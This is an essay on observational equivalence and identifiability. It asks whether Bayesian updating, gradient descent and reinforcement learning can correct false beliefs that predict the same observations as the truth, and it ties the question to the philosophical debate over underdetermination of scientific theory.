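# Can ordinary learning correct beliefs that predict the same observations as the truth?

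## Observational equivalence, identifiability and what counts as ordinary learning

Someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits six different baskets, from ten apples and no oranges to no apples and five oranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this purchase as an example of underdetermination, in which the available evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. Statisticians and economists study much the same situation under the name of identification. Rereading the total does not eliminate any of the six baskets. Counting the pieces of fruit would settle the matter, since each basket holds a different number. Nine pieces, for example, can only mean eight apples and one orange. Weighing the bag would also settle it, unless an orange weighs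 exactly twice as much as an apple, in which case all six baskets weigh the same.

A person, a statistical program or a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) can be in the same position as the reader of that receipt. If a learner is corrected only for wrong predictions or low rewards, it will never be corrected for a false belief that leads to the same predictions and rewards as the truth. Removing that belief might take more data, different data, a different starting bias or a look inside the learner.

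### Ordinary learning

Ordinary learning means changing a learner only through feedback on its predictions or actions. Its three main forms are Bayesian updating, gradient descent and reinforcement learning.

Bayesian updating works on hypotheses. A hypothesis is an account of how the data arise, specific enough to give every possible observation a probability. The learner begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that actually came in, and the posterior is the learner's probability for the hypothesis afterwards. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is

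P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D),

where dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors add up to one. Suppose the learner gives each of the six baskets a prior of one sixth, and a friend then pulls one piece of fruit from the bag at random and gets an apple. The likelihood of that draw is 1 for the basket of ten apples, 8/9 for the basket with one orange, then 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and 0 for the five oranges. After the update the all-apple basket has risen from about 17 percent to 28 percent and the all-orange basket is out. The draw could shift the probabilities because the baskets disagreed about it.

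Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, needs no list of hypotheses. The model has adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the observed outcomes (the average squared error, for example). At each step the algorithm works out which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves a short way in that direction:

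new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

Any beliefs the network has are encoded in its weights, but different weights can produce the same outputs. A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by u and then by v. The settings u = 2, v = 3 and u = 1, v = 6 both multiply the input by six, so they have equal loss on every data set. Which setting training reaches depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to reach one solution rather than another that fits equally well.

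In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward, a number that scores an action. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses a standard version, in which the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth. After it chooses an option and receives a reward r, it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q).

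A second parameter, β, controls how the learner makes its next choice. When β is near zero, it picks almost at random, and when β is very large, it nearly always picks the option it currently rates highest. In this basic version, the learner uses a reward to correct only its estimate for the option it chose, so its estimate for an option it never picks can stay wrong indefinitely.

Editing a network's weights directly or replacing a Bayesian learner's prior by hand does not count as ordinary learning, but supplying a new kind of data does, provided the data still affect the learner through predictions or rewards.

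### Equivalent relative to what?

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent relative to a source of data if they give the same probability to every data set the source could produce. All the hypotheses equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) applies the same definition to the parameters of a statistical model, where two settings are equivalent if they yield the same distribution of data. The two settings of u and v above are equivalent in this sense.

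No test can reliably tell observationally equivalent hypotheses apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) states this result for data from human raters, but it holds generally. Suppose a test uses the data to answer either "first" or "second". The data have the same distribution whichever hypothesis is true, so the test answers "second" with the same probability p in both cases. It is wrong with probability p if the first hypothesis is true and with probability 1 − p if the second is. These probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more. In the worst case, then, the test does no better than a coin toss, whatever the sample size. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) makes the same point, noting that repeated observations cannot separate identical distributions, though they may separate ones that are close.

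A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from a stated source would fix it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, starts from everything one could know from an unlimited amount of the type of data at hand. On this definition, a quantity is identified if each possible state of that knowledge is compatible with only one value of the quantity. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the term in 1949. Koopmans wanted to separate the noise in a small sample from any uncertainty that would remain with an infinite one. More data reduce the noise, but Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, holds that only better data can help with the remaining uncertainty.

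A source that cannot identify a whole hypothesis may still identify particular quantities within it. The number of apples is even in all six baskets, so the receipt shows that the number is even but not what it is. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives the general criterion that a source identifies a quantity exactly when that quantity has the same value in every member of the equivalence class. Whether a quantity is identifiable can also depend on what the source delivered. A total of one dollar could only have been one apple, so the basket is identifiable from a total of one dollar but not from a total of ten.

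Saravanan and colleagues give a good example of how much we can learn depends on how the data are collected. Companies that train AI systems on human preferences often show people two answers and make them pick one. If the picks split evenly, each person may be answering at random and might pick differently on another day, half the people may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and everyone may have chosen arbitrarily because they had to pick. With one anonymous pick per person, these three populations are observationally equivalent, however many people take part. Asking the same people twice reveals a firm split, because they repeat their picks, but it does not separate random answers from missing preferences. Offering a "no preference" button reveals missing preferences but does not separate random answers from a firm split, so telling all three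 apart requires both changes.

### Three grades of agreement

The weakest grade of observational equivalence is agreement on the data seen so far. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) is about tracing a rumor, or anything else that spreads through a network, to its origin. A single record of whom it reached may be consistent with two starting points. If those starting points tend to produce different patterns, though, more data of the same kind, from several independent spreads with the same origin, can be enough to tell them apart.

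In a stronger grade of equivalence, the rival beliefs agree on everything the training source could ever produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and aggression on the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. A researcher who only watches could record ten million children and still be unable to tell which explanation is right. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) says more generally that causal models that disagree about what would happen under an intervention can be indistinguishable however much observational data is collected. Assigning the games at random would be a different source of data, and the explanations predict different results from it.

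Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent in the strongest sense when they predict the same results for every possible experiment. Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon that gives him exactly the experiences an external world would, so nothing he could observe would count against the demon. Philosophers disagree about whether serious scientific theories ever have rivals of this kind, or whether the only examples are skeptical inventions.

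In practice, the line between the two stronger grades of equivalence depends on which experiments people can run. Lewbel mentions an experiment whose outcome depends on temperature, where the experimenter can learn the outcomes only at temperatures the apparatus can reach. Two theories whose predictions differ only at a million degrees may be equivalent for every experiment anyone can run today, but not for every possible experiment.

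### Partial answers

Identification can also be partial, although Manski writes that researchers treated it as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century. A quantity is partially identified, or set-identified, if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. The number of oranges in the basket, for example, could be anything from zero to five. The receipt gives no information about whether the apples were red or green, and Basse and Bojinov call such a quantity strongly non-identifiable.

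Missing data give a more useful case. Suppose 80 percent of a large random sample answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 percent of those say yes, which is 48 percent of the whole sample. The true share of yes is 48 percent if all the nonrespondents would have said no, and 68 percent if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate both ends of that range more precisely, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

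If we assume that the people who didn't respond have the same opinions as those who did, the answer is 60 percent. But no set of returned forms could refute that assumption, since it concerns the forms that never came back. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. He is also unpersuaded by the usual fallback of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, and knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Others, including the philosopher Richard Swinburne, think simplicity is evidence of truth. The disagreement matters for machine learning because a learner's inductive bias acts as such an assumption, whether or not anybody chose it deliberately.

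### Three kinds of stubborn belief

A false belief can survive ordinary learning because it is observationally equivalent to the truth. For example, a man might believe that the light in his refrigerator is always on, when in fact a switch turns it off as the door closes. Either way, he would see the light on whenever he opened the door, so opening it repeatedly won't correct him, but leaving a phone recording inside would.

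A self-sealing belief survives differently, because its holder encounters contrary observations but explains them by changing some other assumption. Sunstein and Vermeule (2008), in *Conspiracy Theories*, treat this as a distinctive feature of conspiracy theories, whose believers may take an attempted rebuttal as further proof. For example, if an official report finds no plot, a believer may conclude that the investigators are part of it. But believers need not all respond this way. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults and found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Of the changes tested, only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

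A self-confirming belief leads its holder to act in ways that never turn up the contrary evidence, even though that evidence exists and the holder would accept it. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, describe a guest at a social event who talks only to people who look approachable. These conversations go well, but the guest never speaks to the other guests, so any mistaken low opinion of them goes untested. Relative to the conversations that take place, the low opinion is observationally equivalent to the truth, so this case overlaps with the refrigerator case. Unlike in that case, the guest could change the source of data by talking to the other guests.

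### When a surviving false belief matters

Many equivalent beliefs are harmless. If only the final product is ever used, it doesn't matter whether a model multiplies by two and then three or by one and then six. The shopper who wants to know how much money is left does not need to know what is in the bag. A false belief matters when it changes what the learner does in a situation that the feedback never covered. The man with the refrigerator is fine until he unscrews the bulb to save electricity, which saves almost none and leaves him without light when he opens the door.

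The evenly split preferences show the same thing, with more at stake because the right response depends on what caused the split. If people answer at random, the developer should average out the noise. If they are firmly divided, the system should give different people different answers. If they have no preference, it should ask for more information or hold back. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule for choosing among these responses stayed near chance when it had only anonymous forced choices, even with 512 per question. The rule chose reliably when people were both asked questions repeatedly and allowed to abstain.

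A decision maker can sometimes act without picking a hypothesis when the source cannot settle the question. Manski recommends keeping the whole identified set and choosing an action that does tolerably well across it, for example by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best action. A host whose guest is allergic to oranges can serve something else without deciding which of the six baskets is the real one. A Bayesian learner can also avoid picking one hypothesis by spreading its posterior over the rivals. A single network trained by gradient descent, however, ends up with one setting of its weights, which determines how it acts in new situations.

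## Why evidence leaves the odds between equivalent hypotheses unchanged

Neither a Bayesian learner nor a neural network can overcome observational equivalence by processing its data better. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same observations, in the same order, forever. A learning method is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns an answer, so at every stage it returns the same answer in both worlds. If the right answer differs between the worlds, the method is wrong in at least one of them.

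This argument holds however the method works. If a network starts with the same weights in both worlds and trains on the same examples in the same order, it ends with the same weights and so the same beliefs. Adding random choices doesn't help, because no test between equivalent hypotheses can do better than a coin toss in the worst case.

The reasoning comes from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods are sure to reach the truth from a given kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the field to work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967, which Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly later developed. *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science* (Kelly, 2022) treats underdetermination as a question about which theories a method can reliably distinguish from a given kind of evidence.

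Glymour applied the argument to psychology. Some researchers try to work out which components the mind has by comparing how healthy and brain-damaged people respond to stimuli. Glymour argued that no amount of this evidence can distinguish between certain arrangements of the components. Since a method's conjectures depend on the evidence, no method is guaranteed to settle on the true arrangement. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a complete set of behavioral observations would be enough to identify it under restrictive assumptions about how the components connect. But those assumptions must rule out arrangements that behavioral evidence can't, so behavior alone can't fully confirm them.

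Equivalence is a stricter condition than being impossible to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the hypothesis that all but finitely many swans are white with the hypothesis that all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings refutes either, since the swans that don't fit could always be the exceptions. Yet if one of the two is true, a learner can find it by switching hypotheses whenever more than 70 percent of the swans seen so far are the color the other hypothesis favors, because the exceptions eventually run out and the switching stops. This method works only because no complete sequence of sightings fits both hypotheses.

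Gold's own example was language learning. A child who hears only correct sentences may guess too large a language, one that also allows "goed" and "mouses". Nothing the child hears will fall outside that guess. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) quotes Gold as writing that "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". That is true if the child's hypotheses only list what is allowed. If they also predict how often each form should turn up, years without "goed" count against the larger language. *Identification of Probabilities* gives an algorithm that deals with such overgeneralization with probability one, under fairly broad conditions and given enough data and computing time.

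Formal learning theory can also treat equivalent hypotheses as one. In Kelly's framework, as *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes it, a hypothesis is the set of data streams on which it holds, so equivalent hypotheses are identical. This definition suits a learner who cares only about observations. An ornithologist can learn in this sense that all observed ravens are black, but if some white ravens stay hidden forever, the belief that all ravens are black will be false and observation will never correct it.

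Learning can be hard even when no two hypotheses predict the same observations. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows that, if a learner assumes nothing about a sequence of zeros and ones, any learning method will fail on incomparably more sequences than it succeeds on. Assumptions can make the problem easy. For example, a learner who knows that the sequence records flips of a coin with a fixed bias can estimate that bias from the data. But even a perfect estimate doesn't show what causes the bias.

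### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Suppose a machine flips a coin and a learner considers three hypotheses:

- A: the coin is heavier on one side, and lands heads with probability 0.8 whoever or whatever flips it.
- B: the coin is fair, but the machine flips it in a way that gives heads with probability 0.8.
- C: the coin and the machine are both fair, so heads has probability 0.5.

Bayes' rule divides every posterior by the same P(D), so that term cancels when we compare two hypotheses:

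P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The posterior odds are therefore the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A and B give every sequence of machine flips the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds between them never change.

Suppose the priors are 0.35 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.5 for C, and 16 of 20 flips come up heads. The likelihood of that sequence is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.000045, under both A and B. Under C it is 0.5²⁰, which is about 47 times smaller. The posterior of C falls to about 0.02, while that of A rises to 0.69 and that of B to 0.29, but the odds between A and B are still 7 to 3.

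The evidence has nearly doubled the probability of both A and B, even though they can't both be true. If the machine is to blame, the learner is now almost twice as confident as before in a false explanation. More flips with the same share of heads would move A toward 0.7 and B toward 0.3, but no further. The learner may have good reasons for favoring A, such as knowing that weighted coins are more common than faulty machines, but those reasons can't come from the flips. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) point out in *Position* that different causal graphs can entail the same independencies among the variables, so the same can happen with cause and effect.

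### How an unidentified quantity can still move

Statisticians often describe this situation in terms of parameters, the adjustable quantities in a model. Let φ (phi) be a parameter that the data identify and ψ (psi) one that they don't. In the coin example, φ is the machine's chance of producing heads, and ψ is whether the coin or the machine is responsible for any bias. For a learner who knows φ, the probability of the data no longer depends on ψ, so

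P(ψ | φ, D) = P(D | φ, ψ) × P(ψ | φ) / P(D | φ) = P(ψ | φ).

In words, the posterior of the unidentified parameter given the identified one equals its prior given the identified one.

Statisticians have drawn different conclusions from this. Joseph Kadane observed in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Dennis Lindley had remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) cites both. Lindley was right about the calculation, because a prior whose probabilities add up to one always yields a posterior. But that posterior may contain no information about ψ that wasn't already in the prior. Dale Poirier concluded in 1998 that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", a phrase repeated in *The Bayesian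 Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025).

Poirier also distinguished between learning about ψ when φ is already known, which the equation rules out, and learning about ψ overall, which can happen if the prior links the two. For example, suppose a man wonders whether anyone lives in the house across the street. Let φ = 1 if its lights come on every evening and ψ = 1 if someone lives there. He thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone lives there if the lights come on and a 20 percent chance if they don't, and he starts with even odds on the lights. His initial probability that someone lives there is

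0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Once he has watched for long enough to be sure about the lights, the probability rises to 0.9. More evenings of watching won't change it, because lights on a timer look the same from the street.

So the man has learned something from the lights, but how much depended on the figures 0.9 and 0.2, which he can't check by watching the lights. A woman next door who thinks timers are common might see the same lights and raise her estimate that someone lives there only from 0.3 to 0.4. If the house is empty and the lights are on a timer, the evidence has moved both of them further from the truth.

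A strong enough link can even produce certainty. Florens and Simoni give an example in which the data identify only the sum of two numbers. If the prior makes the numbers equal with certainty, a learner who finds that the sum is 10 becomes certain that both are 5, even if they are really 8 and 2. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification completely artificial. They also show that in some models with infinitely many parameters, a less extreme prior can identify ψ, because φ then contains enough information to work out ψ. The step from φ to ψ still depends on how the prior relates them.

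### What the convergence theorems promise

Several well-known theorems guarantee some form of convergence for a Bayesian learner as data accumulate. They are consistent with the argument above because each either assumes identifiability, meaning that different hypotheses predict different observations, or guarantees something weaker than convergence to the true hypothesis.

The oldest such result is Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) proves a version in which the true parameter is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, and the observations are drawn independently from the distribution that goes with it. If different parameter values always give different distributions, a condition called identifiability, then with probability one the posterior concentrates around the true value as observations accumulate. The proof works because long-run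 frequencies determine the distribution of the data, and identifiability ensures that the distribution determines the parameter. If two parameter values give the same distribution, the distribution doesn't determine which one is true.

Sometimes this failure is harmless. A mixture model treats a population as a blend of groups, and swapping the names "group 1" and "group 2" changes the parameters but not the distribution. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) avoids the problem by restricting the parameters so that only one labeling of the groups remains, and applies Doob's theorem to the restricted model. This loses nothing because the labels had no meaning. But treating "heavy coin" and "faulty machine" as two labels for one hypothesis would erase a practical difference, since they require different repairs.

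Doob's theorem also allows exceptions among parameter values to which the prior gives zero probability. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a learner who is certain from the start that the parameter is zero. The theorem still holds, but if the parameter has any other value, the learner will never discover it. Miller thinks critics who dwell on such cases miss the point, because with a well-chosen prior on finitely many parameters, the set of exceptions has zero volume. But Miller concedes that the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular value is an exception, and that with infinitely many parameters there can be many exceptions even with a prior that looks sensible.

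Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 doesn't depend on the truth being a draw from the prior. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits. If q is the true probability of an observation Y and q_h the probability that hypothesis h gives it, the divergence is

KL = average of log(q(Y) / q_h(Y)),

where the average is over observations from the true distribution. It is zero if h gives the right distribution and positive otherwise. Roughly, if the prior gives some probability to the hypotheses within every positive divergence of the truth, however small, then the posterior concentrates around the true distribution of the data.

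Schwartz's result is a guarantee about the distribution, but the learner may want to know the parameter. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) argue in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* that identifiability extends the result from the distribution to the parameter. They need a slightly stronger form of identifiability than usual, which also excludes parameter values far from the truth whose distributions come arbitrarily close to the true one. Such near-copies involve probability curves that oscillate faster and faster around the true curve. In a model with finitely many parameters, someone who already knew the truth would have to build in these oscillations deliberately, but they can arise naturally in more flexible models.

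Robert Berk's 1966 theorem covers misspecified learners, whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Their posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that diverge least from the true distribution. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner who allows only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6. The paper's version of the theorem requires some technical conditions and a prior that gives weight to every allowed value. It also assumes that the learner doesn't affect the data, though a learner that acts can. Equivalent hypotheses always have the same divergence, so Berk's theorem never implies that a learner will eliminate one and keep the other.

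### A tie in fit is different from equivalence

Two hypotheses can also have the same divergence without being equivalent. Esponda and Pouzo take an example from Berk in which the coin is again fair but the learner allows only 0.25 and 0.75. These values are equally far from 0.5, so they fit equally badly in the long run. But every flip favors one of them. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the odds after any number of flips are therefore

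3^(heads − tails).

The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any limit in both directions. After 55 heads and 45 tails, for example, the learner gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of 0.75. When the counts are equal again, the odds are even, and if tails later lead by 10, the learner is just as sure of 0.25. These swings continue forever, whatever prior the learner started with, as long as it gave both values some probability.

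With A and B, by contrast, no flip ever changes the odds. The swinging learner could notice that half the flips are heads, which neither of its hypotheses predicts. If it added 0.5 to the values it allows, it would soon settle on the truth. But a learner that checked the predictions of A and B against the machine's flips would find nothing wrong with either, even if it already had the true hypothesis on its list.

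### Do priors wash out?

The standard Bayesian reply to worries about priors is that enough data will remove the priors' influence. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It shows that if two people see the same data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks might happen, their probabilities for all future events converge as the data accumulate. This holds even for events that depend on the whole future, such as the long-run share of heads in repeated coin tosses. The theorem doesn't require identifiability.

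Without the condition about what is possible, predictions may never merge. If one person is certain that heads has probability 0.8 and another is certain that it has probability 0.5, they will never agree. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary for predictions to merge. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem, on its Bayesian reading, is only about a Bayesian's beliefs, so predictions that merge need not be accurate. Merging does imply accuracy if the data come from a process the learner considers possible in this sense.

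But the theorem guarantees only agreement about future observations. Suppose a gambler suspects the coin and has the priors given earlier: 0.35 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.5 for C. A mechanic is more confident that everything is fair but otherwise suspects the machine, and has priors of 0.03 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.9 for C. They watch the machine together, and 80 percent of the flips come up heads.

| | Before any flips | After 20 flips | After 40 flips |
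|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's probability that the next flip is heads | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mechanic's probability that the next flip is heads | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gambler's odds on the coin against the machine | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| Mechanic's odds on the coin against the machine | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |

The priors no longer affect the predictions, but they still affect which explanation the gambler and the mechanic each favor. If the two bet with each other on the machine's flips, they would soon run out of bets that both found attractive. They would still disagree about whether to replace the coin or repair the machine.

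The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that lasting disagreement can also arise when people are uncertain about how the evidence relates to the truth. In a simple example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the truth is either "A" or "B", and each signal matches it with a known probability above one half. Anyone who gives both possibilities some probability eventually learns which is right. Suppose instead that the source could be either right 80 percent of the time or wrong 80 percent of the time, and that over the long run 80 percent of its signals are "A". Either the answer is "A" and the source is good, or the answer is "B" and the source is misleading. Someone who began with even odds on "A" and a 5 percent suspicion that the source is misleading ends up 95 percent sure of "A". Someone with the same suspicion who began by giving "A"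 only a 2 percent chance ends up at 28 percent, even though both people expect the same signals from then on.

In unusual cases, even predictions fail to merge. The theorem assumes that probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference don't require this. Pomatto and colleagues point out that without it, two opinions can give every finite record of observations the same probability while disagreeing about the infinite sequence. A learner whose opinion is an average of the two will never move closer to either, since every record supports them equally.

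The gambler and the mechanic could separate A from B more easily by flipping the coin by hand. Under A, the probability of heads is still 0.8, but under B it is now 0.5, so 16 heads in 20 hand flips would multiply the odds of A over B by 47. The gambler's odds would rise from 7:3 to about 110:1, and the mechanic's from 3:7 to about 20:1.

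## Whether theories exist that no experiment could tell apart

The gambler and the mechanic can settle their disagreement by flipping the coin by hand. But some philosophers argue that every scientific theory has rivals that no experiment could distinguish from it. If they are right, the strongest grade of observational equivalence applies to scientific theories as well as to Descartes's demon, and scientists often have no better source of data for choosing between them.

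The argument belongs to a dispute about how much of science to believe. Realists hold that the success of our best theories is good reason to believe in the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons. Anti-realists hold that it is only a reason to trust what the theories imply about things we can observe. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, sets out the anti-realists' argument as two premises:

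1. Every scientific theory has rivals that contradict it but have the same observable consequences.
2. Nothing except its observable consequences can count for or against a theory.

It follows that no theory is better supported than all its rivals, so the evidence never gives us reason to believe any particular theory.

Theories that no experiment could tell apart are a problem only if they contradict each other. *Underdetermination in Science* gives the example of two theories that differ only because one uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. They give different numbers for a room's temperature, but they don't contradict each other.

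### Newton's moving universes

The standard example comes from Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. Newton believed that a body can be at rest or in motion absolutely, not only relative to other bodies, and that the solar system's center of gravity is at absolute rest. Van Fraassen compared this theory with versions in which the center of gravity moves at a constant absolute velocity. There is one version for every speed and direction, and they all predict the same observations as Newton's.

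The reason is a short piece of algebra. In Newton's theory, gravity gives body i the acceleration

aᵢ = sum over all other bodies j of G × mⱼ × (xⱼ − xᵢ) / |xⱼ − xᵢ|³,

where x is a body's position, m its mass and G a constant. Now add vt to every position, where t is the time. The differences xⱼ − xᵢ stay the same because vt cancels, and the accelerations stay the same because moving at a constant velocity adds nothing to them. So the shifted motions obey the same law, and the distance between any two bodies at any moment is what it was before. A passenger on a smooth train can look out of the window to find out whether it is moving, but nobody can look out of the universe.

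A realist who accepts Newton's theory as he stated it must think that one value of v is correct, even though no evidence could show which. Van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, avoids this problem. On this view, science aims only for theories that are right about everything observable, and all the versions meet that standard equally well.

Critics replied that the same caution should stop us from trusting a theory's predictions about things nobody has observed yet, since those could also be wrong. Van Fraassen accepted that trusting them is a risk. But he thought it was the smallest risk we can take if we want to use the theory at all, and that taking it doesn't justify taking a larger one.

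### Equivalent today or forever?

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin published the best-known reply to the underdetermination argument in 1991. Against the first premise, they pointed out that new instruments change what people can observe. They added that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how a telescope works, and that scientists add to and revise these assumptions. Two theories with the same observable consequences now may therefore have different ones later.

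The history of science contains such cases. In the seventeenth century, Newton thought that light consists of particles, while Christiaan Huygens thought it was a wave. Both theories could explain phenomena such as refraction, and Tulodziecki writes that the tie lasted almost a hundred years, until the white spot experiment. In that experiment, light shining past a small round obstacle produces a bright spot in the middle of the shadow, as the wave theory predicts.

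The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard replies. One is to compare complete systems of belief, which already include all the auxiliary assumptions, so no later change of assumptions can separate them. The other is that the anti-realist doesn't need any particular rival to last. If a theory always has some equivalent rival, there is always a reason to doubt it.

Laudan and Leplin show that it is hard to be sure an equivalence is permanent, but not that no equivalence is permanent. Their point also helps little when a learner can't build new instruments. A program that receives only a fixed stream of numbers can't distinguish theories that predict the same stream, even if scientists could build an instrument that would tell them apart.

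### Rivals made to order

Even if some theories have permanent rivals, the first premise says that they all do. Since no one can go through every theory in turn, the philosopher André Kukla argued that proving the premise requires a recipe that turns any theory T into an equivalent rival. Several recipes exist:

- T is false, but everything it implies about observable things is true.
- The world obeys T whenever someone is observing it, and obeys different laws the rest of the time.
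- Powerful beings have built a copy of the universe that T describes, and it runs on a machine that they sometimes switch off for repairs.

The inhabitants of the copied universe would never notice the repairs, because they would be switched off too.

Many philosophers object that such rivals are parasitic, because they take all their predictions from T and have no explanation of their own for what we observe. If scientists replaced T with a better theory, the recipe would produce a rival to that one too. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, adds that these rivals only repeat the problem of Descartes's demon. They cast as much doubt on the existence of tables as on the existence of electrons, so they don't reveal any special problem with science. According to Tulodziecki, a recipe that works for every theory threatens all knowledge and not science in particular, while rivals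 that come out of actual science threaten science more directly but can't be guaranteed to exist for every theory.

This is a good reply to the anti-realist, but it doesn't help a learner that already believes one of the made-up rivals. Most people give such hypotheses a very low prior, but a learner that started out thinking a rival much more likely than the theory the rival copies would continue to think so, because both predict the same observations.

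John Earman argued in 1993 that physics contains at least two serious cases of rivals that aren't parasitic. The first is between Newton's theory, in which gravity is a force, and a theory with no such force, in which curved space-time produces exactly the same orbits. The second concerns the overall shape of the universe. General relativity allows universes with different shapes that look the same to any observer inside them, even one who lives forever, because light from the parts that differ never reaches the observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Manchak has argued that this problem remains even if we assume that the laws we find locally hold everywhere.

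Earman suspected that we don't know of more theories that no experiment could tell apart only because we lack imagination. Most philosophers of science disagree. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and a few examples from that field aren't enough to show that theories about digestion or earthquakes have equivalent rivals too. Philip Kitcher answered the anti-realist with "give us a rival explanation", and only then would he consider whether it was serious enough to reduce his confidence.

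### One theory in two wordings

Some philosophers suggest that theories that predict exactly the same observations are usually the same theory stated differently, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different scales for the same temperatures. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) notes that philosophers can prove two theories equivalent within a single journal article. He argues that so short a proof is possible only if the theories have very similar structures, so we can't rule out that they are two formulations of one theory. If one of them has something extra, that part isn't needed for the predictions and may not represent anything real.

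Acuña applies this reasoning to van Fraassen's example in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*. Absolute velocity plays no part in any of Newton's predictions, and physicists can state his theory without it by using a structure called neo-Newtonian space-time. In this structure, it makes sense to ask whether two events happened in the same place only if they happened at the same time. There is therefore no absolute fact about whether a body stays in the same place over time, and so no absolute velocity. Acceleration still makes sense, because we can compare a body's motion with that of something coasting freely. Removing absolute velocity also removes the infinitely many rival theories that differed only in its value.

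Einstein argued similarly in 1905. In the physics of the time, a magnet moving past a wire created an electric field, which produced a current. If the wire moved past the magnet instead, there was no such field, but a different force in the wire produced exactly the same current. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation, in which the magnet and the wire move relative to each other. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, take this as proof that the response is sometimes right.

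But they also show that it is a gamble, because the two descriptions agree only if there is no absolute motion, and nobody can be certain of that. If physicists came to accept David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, they would have to bring back the absolute velocities that Einstein rejected. Frost-Arnold and Magnus therefore recommend against merging two theories if future instruments might well detect the difference, as with neutrinos before the first neutrino detectors, or if the disputed part is helping scientists develop the theory.

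Physicists have even benefited from merging theories too early. From 1926 they treated Erwin Schrödinger's and Werner Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics as one theory, although the two did not yet have the same observable consequences. John von Neumann later found a more general theory that covered the successors of both.

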